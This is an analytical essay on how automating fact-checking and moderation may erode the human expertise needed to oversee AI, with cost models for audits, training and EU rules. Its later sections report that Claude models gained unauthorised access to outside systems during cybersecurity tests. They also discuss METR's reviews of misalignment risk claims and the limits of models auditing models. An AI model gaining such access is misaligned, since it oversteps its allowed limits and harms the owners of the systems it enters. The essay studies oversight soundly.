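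In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and their less exposed peers at 19%. If employment in the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 105, a 19% gap would put employment in the exposed group at 85. The figure is therefore not the share of young workers in exposed jobs who lost them. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

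One explanation they offer, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, is that models learn the codified knowledge in books more easily than the tips and tricks people pick up through experience. Young workers mostly have the codified kind. If that is right, employers are keeping people who already have practical knowledge while taking away others' chance to gain it, which is very close to the erosion argument.

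Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers are struggling but call the AI diagnosis flawed. Others have suggested that rising interest rates led companies to stop hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment as a whole but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

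A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The shortfall comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI only as a possible cause. The estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

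*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), however, reports more recent figures showing that openings in October reached their highest rate since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, two fields vulnerable to AI. The hiring rate hardly changed, though, so employers may be advertising jobs without filling them.

None of these studies separates out fact-checkers, moderators or newsroom researchers. Lost funding explains the cuts at fact-checking organisations and newsrooms better than AI does. But beginners who aren't hired miss the same training, whatever the reason.

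A hiring freeze reduces the number of skilled checkers gradually. Suppose an industry has 100 skilled checkers and loses a tenth of those remaining each year. After five years without hiring, 59 remain. If hiring then resumes and recruits need three years to become fully skilled, only 43 of the original checkers will remain when the first recruits are ready. The quality of the work might show little sign of trouble for most of the first five years.

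### What leaves with a team

There is much less research on what knowledge organisations lose. A team knows things like which official answers the phone, which expert was wrong last time and why a rule has an odd exception. Full Fact and other fact-checkers record some of this in their published articles, but often only the people who made a platform's decision know the reasons for it.

Suppose a team of 12 knows many such things, and three people know each of them. If six people leave at random, the team loses about 9% of what it knew, on average, because that is the chance that all three people who know a given thing are among the six. If nine leave, it loses about 38%, and if the company dissolves the team, the company loses everything that nobody wrote down. Shrinking a team can therefore do little damage at first, but the damage grows quickly as more people leave.

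The evidence that this happens in verification comes from anecdotes, such as the Meta employee's account of teams that no longer existed. Good records would limit the loss, and a model that can search them might make old decisions easier to find than when somebody had to remember them. But records can't capture knowledge that people can't put into words, and they don't help when a source will talk only to a reporter they trust.

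### Practice that is not worth keeping

Some routine work is a poor way to learn and harms the people who do it. A moderator who has removed a thousand beheading videos will learn very little from the next one. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) describes interviews with 16 Reddit moderators, who found that an automated filter took over menial tasks and spared them emotional strain. The filter also needed regular updates, which fell to the few moderators with the skill to make them. Automation can thus remove unskilled work and create skilled work, though the skilled work goes to fewer people.

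*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises the opposite worry. The paper concerns people who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. It argues that campaigners who presented moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to automate the work instead of improving conditions and making better use of moderators' expertise. The two positions are partly compatible, because a platform could automate obvious violations and still pay people properly to judge ambiguous posts. It could also make some of that practice less harmful, for example by modifying hateful text to protect the moderators who read it, as *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes.

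AI can also give the feedback that routine work lacks. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), people wrote notes on posts, as in Community Notes, and then revised them after receiving supportive, neutral or critical AI feedback. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes, and the researchers conclude that the feedback improved them. This does not prove that the writers became more skilled. Rani and colleagues' participants also did well with AI but did not improve at working without it. Testing for a gain in skill would require each person to write another note alone.

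At about 1 cent a post, a model could give a moderator such feedback on all 1,500 decisions they make in a week for $15. But moderators might also learn the model's mistakes, and would then be less likely to notice them.

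## How much human expertise oversight needs and who would pay for it

Losing the skill of checking information matters only if somebody will still need it. Even if somebody does, no one may be willing to pay to keep it, because a platform can afford human checkers and still have little reason to train them.

### What human overseers do

People do five main jobs for AI systems that check information:

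- writing the answer keys that developers use to train and test models
- auditing random samples of a model's decisions
- deciding appeals
- judging new kinds of case that no rule or earlier decision covers
- reviewing what developers claim about their own systems

These jobs require different amounts of skill. Most people could probably learn to label obvious nudity in a day, but deciding an appeal over a Slovak slur requires knowing how Slovaks use the word.

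Someone has to judge what the rule should be for new kinds of cases. For example, a video of an atrocity can look like extremist propaganda and also be evidence of a war crime. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the American digital-rights group EFF, cites research on how automated removals affect people who document human-rights abuses. A model can apply an exception for evidence once the rules contain one, but somebody first has to notice the harm and decide what the exception should cover.

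### Reviewing a developer's claims

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviews what developers say about the dangers of their systems. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

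An earlier review, METR (2026), found more ordinary mistakes in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's models were used. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

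Finding such faults takes knowledge of statistics and machine learning, which people don't usually learn by moderating posts or checking news. Losing fact-checkers and moderators would therefore do little direct damage to this kind of oversight, though it would do much more damage to audits, appeals and answer keys.

Few people review developers' claims, and the companies they review don't pay them. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has about 35 employees, so it doesn't have enough people to place six at each of six developers.

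*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, has no authority over Anthropic and is too close to the company. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which SE Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether METR meets that standard depends largely on whether free access counts as payment.

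Anthropic also controls part of what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the information could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

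### How many labels an audit takes

An audit estimates how often a model is wrong by having people label a random sample of its decisions. The number of labels depends on the error rate and on how precise the estimate has to be:

Sample size = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin of error²

If a model's error rate is about 2%, estimating it to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 3,000 decisions (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005², where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence). The sample size is almost the same whether the model made a million decisions or a billion.

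An audit of 3,000 labels costs about $1,950 at 65 cents a label, the price of a human review in the Zefr study. But a platform may want a separate estimate for every combination of language and rule. If it has 50 languages and 20 rules and audits each combination monthly, it needs 50 × 20 × 12 × 3,000 = 36 million labels a year, which cost about $23 million.

| Audit design | Labels a year | Cost a year |
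|---|---|---|
| Monthly, every language and rule | 36 million | $23.4 million |
| Monthly, to within one point instead of half a point | 9 million | $5.9 million |
| Quarterly | 12 million | $7.8 million |
| Monthly, with the languages in 10 groups | 7.2 million | $4.7 million |
| Quarterly, with the languages in 10 groups | 2.4 million | $1.6 million |

The cheaper designs find fewer problems. With quarterly audits, a fault that appears just after one audit can go undetected for three months. Pooling results across languages can hide a fault completely. If a model is wrong 1% of the time in four languages and 6% of the time in a fifth, a pooled audit with equal samples from each language gives only the 2% average.

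Auditors' mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no decisions, reviewers are wrong on 2.7%, as in the Zefr study, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on (0.02 × 0.973) + (0.98 × 0.027) = 4.6% of items, so the audit's estimate will be more than twice the model's real error rate. Using the majority view of three reviewers lowers the estimate to about 2.2% but triples the cost of the monthly audit to $70 million. A platform may need better reviewers to audit an accurate model than the ones the model replaced.

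The cost rises far more when violations are rare, because measuring how many a model misses requires a sample of violations. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 3,000 posts contains about three violations. Finding 3,000 would take 3 million labels, or nearly $2 million for one language and one rule. Doing this every month for all 1,000 combinations of language and rule would cost about $23 billion a year.

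Nobody would pay that, so auditors need software to pick out posts for them to check. Suppose it marks 1% of posts as suspicious, and these contain 80% of the violations. Then 8% of the suspicious posts break the rule, and a sample of 3,000 contains about 240 violations instead of three. The remaining violations are scattered among ordinary-looking posts at a rate of about one in 5,000. The moderation model probably misses these too, and they are still very expensive to find.

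### Whether models can audit models

If models can check information more cheaply than people, they may also be able to check each other. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, and the paper describes a search for other cases among about 481 million transcripts (records of what the models did). A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them all. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At five minutes a transcript, the same review would have taken about 400 people a year.

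Models can also catch mistakes that human checkers miss, as some of the *NewsBench* disputes suggest. The case for model auditors is strongest when work takes a long time to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. If an expert spent one day checking each of 3,000 such tasks at Full Fact's average pay, a single audit would cost nearly $1 million.

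But Anthropic's search also shows how a model's audit can fail. An earlier search, which relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. One of them contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found the gap only while collecting files to share with METR. People searching in a hurry might have missed those transcripts too, but the prospect of outside review led Anthropic to look again.

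The later search is also a weak test of Claude's accuracy, because nobody knows how many incidents there were. Even a reviewer that catches half of such incidents would find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding several hundred staged incidents among real transcripts and counting how many Claude catches.

Independence is another problem. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. Claude may well find errors in the reasoning, but Anthropic trained it and decides what it reads. A model from another developer would be more independent, though it could share some of Claude's blind spots.

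Combining the two methods can reduce human work. A model audits every decision, and people recheck a random sample of its audits to measure how far its estimate is off. Suppose the model catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 0.2% of correct decisions. Its verdict is then wrong on about 0.6% of items, and people need to recheck only about 900 items instead of 3,000 to get an equally precise estimate. The reduction is approximate because 900 items would contain only five or six wrong verdicts. If the model caught half of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct decisions, people would have to check as many items as they would without it.

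A better auditing model reduces the number of human labels needed, but a platform that stopped collecting them would no longer know how good the auditing model was. Adding a third model to check the auditing model doesn't solve this if all three models make the same mistakes.

### How quickly the pool of experts shrinks

At the pace of Facebook's reviewers in Phoenix, one person makes about 96,000 decisions a year, so the 36 million labels in the monthly audit would take 375 full-time reviewers. With a good auditing model, about 115 would be enough. Whether enough people will be available depends on how many leave the work and how many learn it:

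Experts next year = experts this year × (1 − share who leave) + newly trained juniors

The table starts with 1,000 experts.

| Share who leave each year | Years until half are left, with no juniors | Experts after 10 years, no juniors | With 50 juniors a year | With 100 juniors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 599 | 1,000 | 1,401 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 349 | 674 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 107 | 331 | 554 |

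If the rates stay the same, the pool of experts eventually settles at the number of juniors who join each year divided by the share of experts who leave each year. With 50 juniors a year and 10% leaving, that is 50 ÷ 0.10 = 500 experts. Halving the share who leave has the same long-run effect as doubling the number of juniors, and may be easier, since better pay or less disturbing work can persuade people to stay.

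A shrinking pool of experts becomes a shortage only when it falls below the number oversight needs. If 10% leave each year and no juniors join, a pool of 1,000 would fall below 375 in the tenth year but stay above 115 for about 20 years. The argument that automation uses up the expertise it needs is therefore weaker if auditing models improve quickly, because oversight would then need fewer experts.

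Small languages could run out of experts much sooner, and even a thousand experts in English can't replace them. If each expert has a 10% chance of leaving each year, a language with two experts has a 42% chance of losing both within ten years.

### Why employers underpay for training

The economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) why employers are reluctant to pay for general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms. Suppose it costs $30,000 to teach a junior to check sources, and the junior's work is then worth $15,000 more a year. A rival that paid nothing for the training can offer nearly all of that $15,000 as extra pay. The first employer must match the offer or lose the worker, and either way it doesn't recover the $30,000.

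Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learned. Juniors in verification may be unable to do that because many already earn little, and they have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect models to take over the job. The result is an externality, since later employers and the public benefit from training that neither they nor the first employer will pay for.

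Some firms pay anyway, because workers don't leave the moment a rival offers more. If the employer keeps $10,000 of the $15,000 and gives the rest to the worker as a rise, training pays when:

Yearly gain the employer keeps ÷ share who leave each year > cost of training

If 10% of trained workers leave each year, each stays for ten years on average and the employer gains $100,000 per worker. If 40% leave, the average falls to two and a half years and the gain to $25,000, which is less than the training cost. An employer therefore has a reason to train newspaper checkers who stay for a decade, but not outsourced moderators who soon leave. Firms also have more reason to teach skills that rivals can't use, such as the details of their own rules.

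A company may also pay for human judgement when that judgement improves its own product. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Meta's infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to labelling data for AI training. But Meta transferred existing staff to do this work, and some teams lost people with critical knowledge of their systems. Gergely also argues that workers get less mentoring in very small teams, so a company that shrinks its teams may unintentionally train fewer people.

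### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act requires some human involvement in appeals. Under Article 20, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a platform must give people who complain a reasoned decision. Paragraph 6 requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise these decisions and bars platforms from making them solely by automated means. The Act has applied to online intermediaries generally since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online.

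Supervision under Article 20 could mean much less than reading every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording seems to let people play a higher-level role. At 65 cents per appeal, having a person review all 165 million appeals by EU users would cost about $107 million, while reviewing a random 1% would cost about $1.1 million. Article 20 also applies only to complaints, so it does not require a person to check decisions that nobody appeals.

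The AI Act's stricter rules on oversight cover only systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them and, for example, stop them. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, according to the text published by DATUREX. Article 26, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

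These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment delayed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the oversight duties unchanged, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

Even after 2027, the duties will mostly not apply to verification work. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among its high-risk uses, but not ordinary content moderation or fact-checking. Neither law requires employers to train successors. A company can comply by hiring someone another company trained, but if every company does this, there may eventually be nobody to hire.

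### Ways to pay for human checkers

The table compares five remedies for one large platform or, in the case of licensing, for fact-checkers worldwide. The amounts are rough and depend on the assumptions explained below.

| Remedy | Who pays | Amount a year | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human audits | The platform | $8 million to $23 million | Error rates by language and rule |
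| Reserve team of 250 people | The platform | $19 million | People who keep practising |
| Paid apprenticeships | Government, or employers jointly | $10 million | 100 new experts a year |
| Levy of 0.01% of revenue | The platform | $23 million from Meta | Whatever the law specifies |
| Licensing fees | AI companies | Up to $73 million | Published fact-checks |

Mandatory audits create steady work for skilled checkers, and the range in the table runs from quarterly to monthly audits. But platforms have an incentive to buy the cheapest labels they can and to welcome reviewers who agree with their models. A regulator could choose the sample itself and hide items with known answers in it. If it hid 200 of these items, a reviewer who was wrong 10% of the time would get about 20 of them wrong.

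A reserve team keeps checking by hand so that its members don't lose the skill. The estimate is based on five people for each of 50 languages, at Full Fact's average staff cost of about $74,000. The team couldn't take over if the models failed, because 250 people making 400 decisions a day each could handle only 100,000 items a day, and TikTok alone removes about 1.9 million videos a day. The team could handle the most serious cases and write new labels while engineers repaired the model.

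The same 250 people could produce 24 million labels a year, twice what the quarterly audit needs, so paying for audits and a reserve team separately makes little sense. If the reserve team did the audits, a platform would get both the error rates and the practice for one set of wages. The platform would also have to protect the team's budget in quiet years, when the team appears to be doing nothing essential. The precedent from 2020 is discouraging, because EFF asked that the automation adopted by platforms during the pandemic be temporary, and it became permanent.

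Publicly funded apprenticeships address the training problem most directly, because the employer no longer has to recover the cost. The $10 million would cover 100 two-year apprenticeships at $50,000 a year each, including supervision, and would produce 100 experts only if every apprentice finished. If 30% dropped out, a programme would need 143 apprentices to produce 100 experts. The graduates also need jobs. If a lack of work raised the share of experts who leave each year from 10% to 20%, 100 new experts a year would eventually support a pool of 500 instead of 1,000. Half the public money for training would then be wasted, unless something like mandatory audits created demand for the graduates.

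A levy could pay for any of these. Gergely puts Meta's annual revenue at $228 billion, so a levy of 0.01% would raise about $23 million, enough for the monthly audits. About 0.03% would cover $73 million, the highest estimate of what all the world's tagged fact-checks cost. The largest platforms could therefore afford the levy, but small ones might not, and a law might exempt them. Deciding who distributes the money is harder. A government that funds fact-checkers directly can punish those that embarrass it, so an independent body would have to make the grants, preferably for several years at a time.

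Licensing fees avoid that danger because AI companies pay them. But the fees would reward only organisations that publish their work. A moderator who decides appeals in Slovak, or an auditor who labels a confidential sample, produces nothing that an AI company could license.
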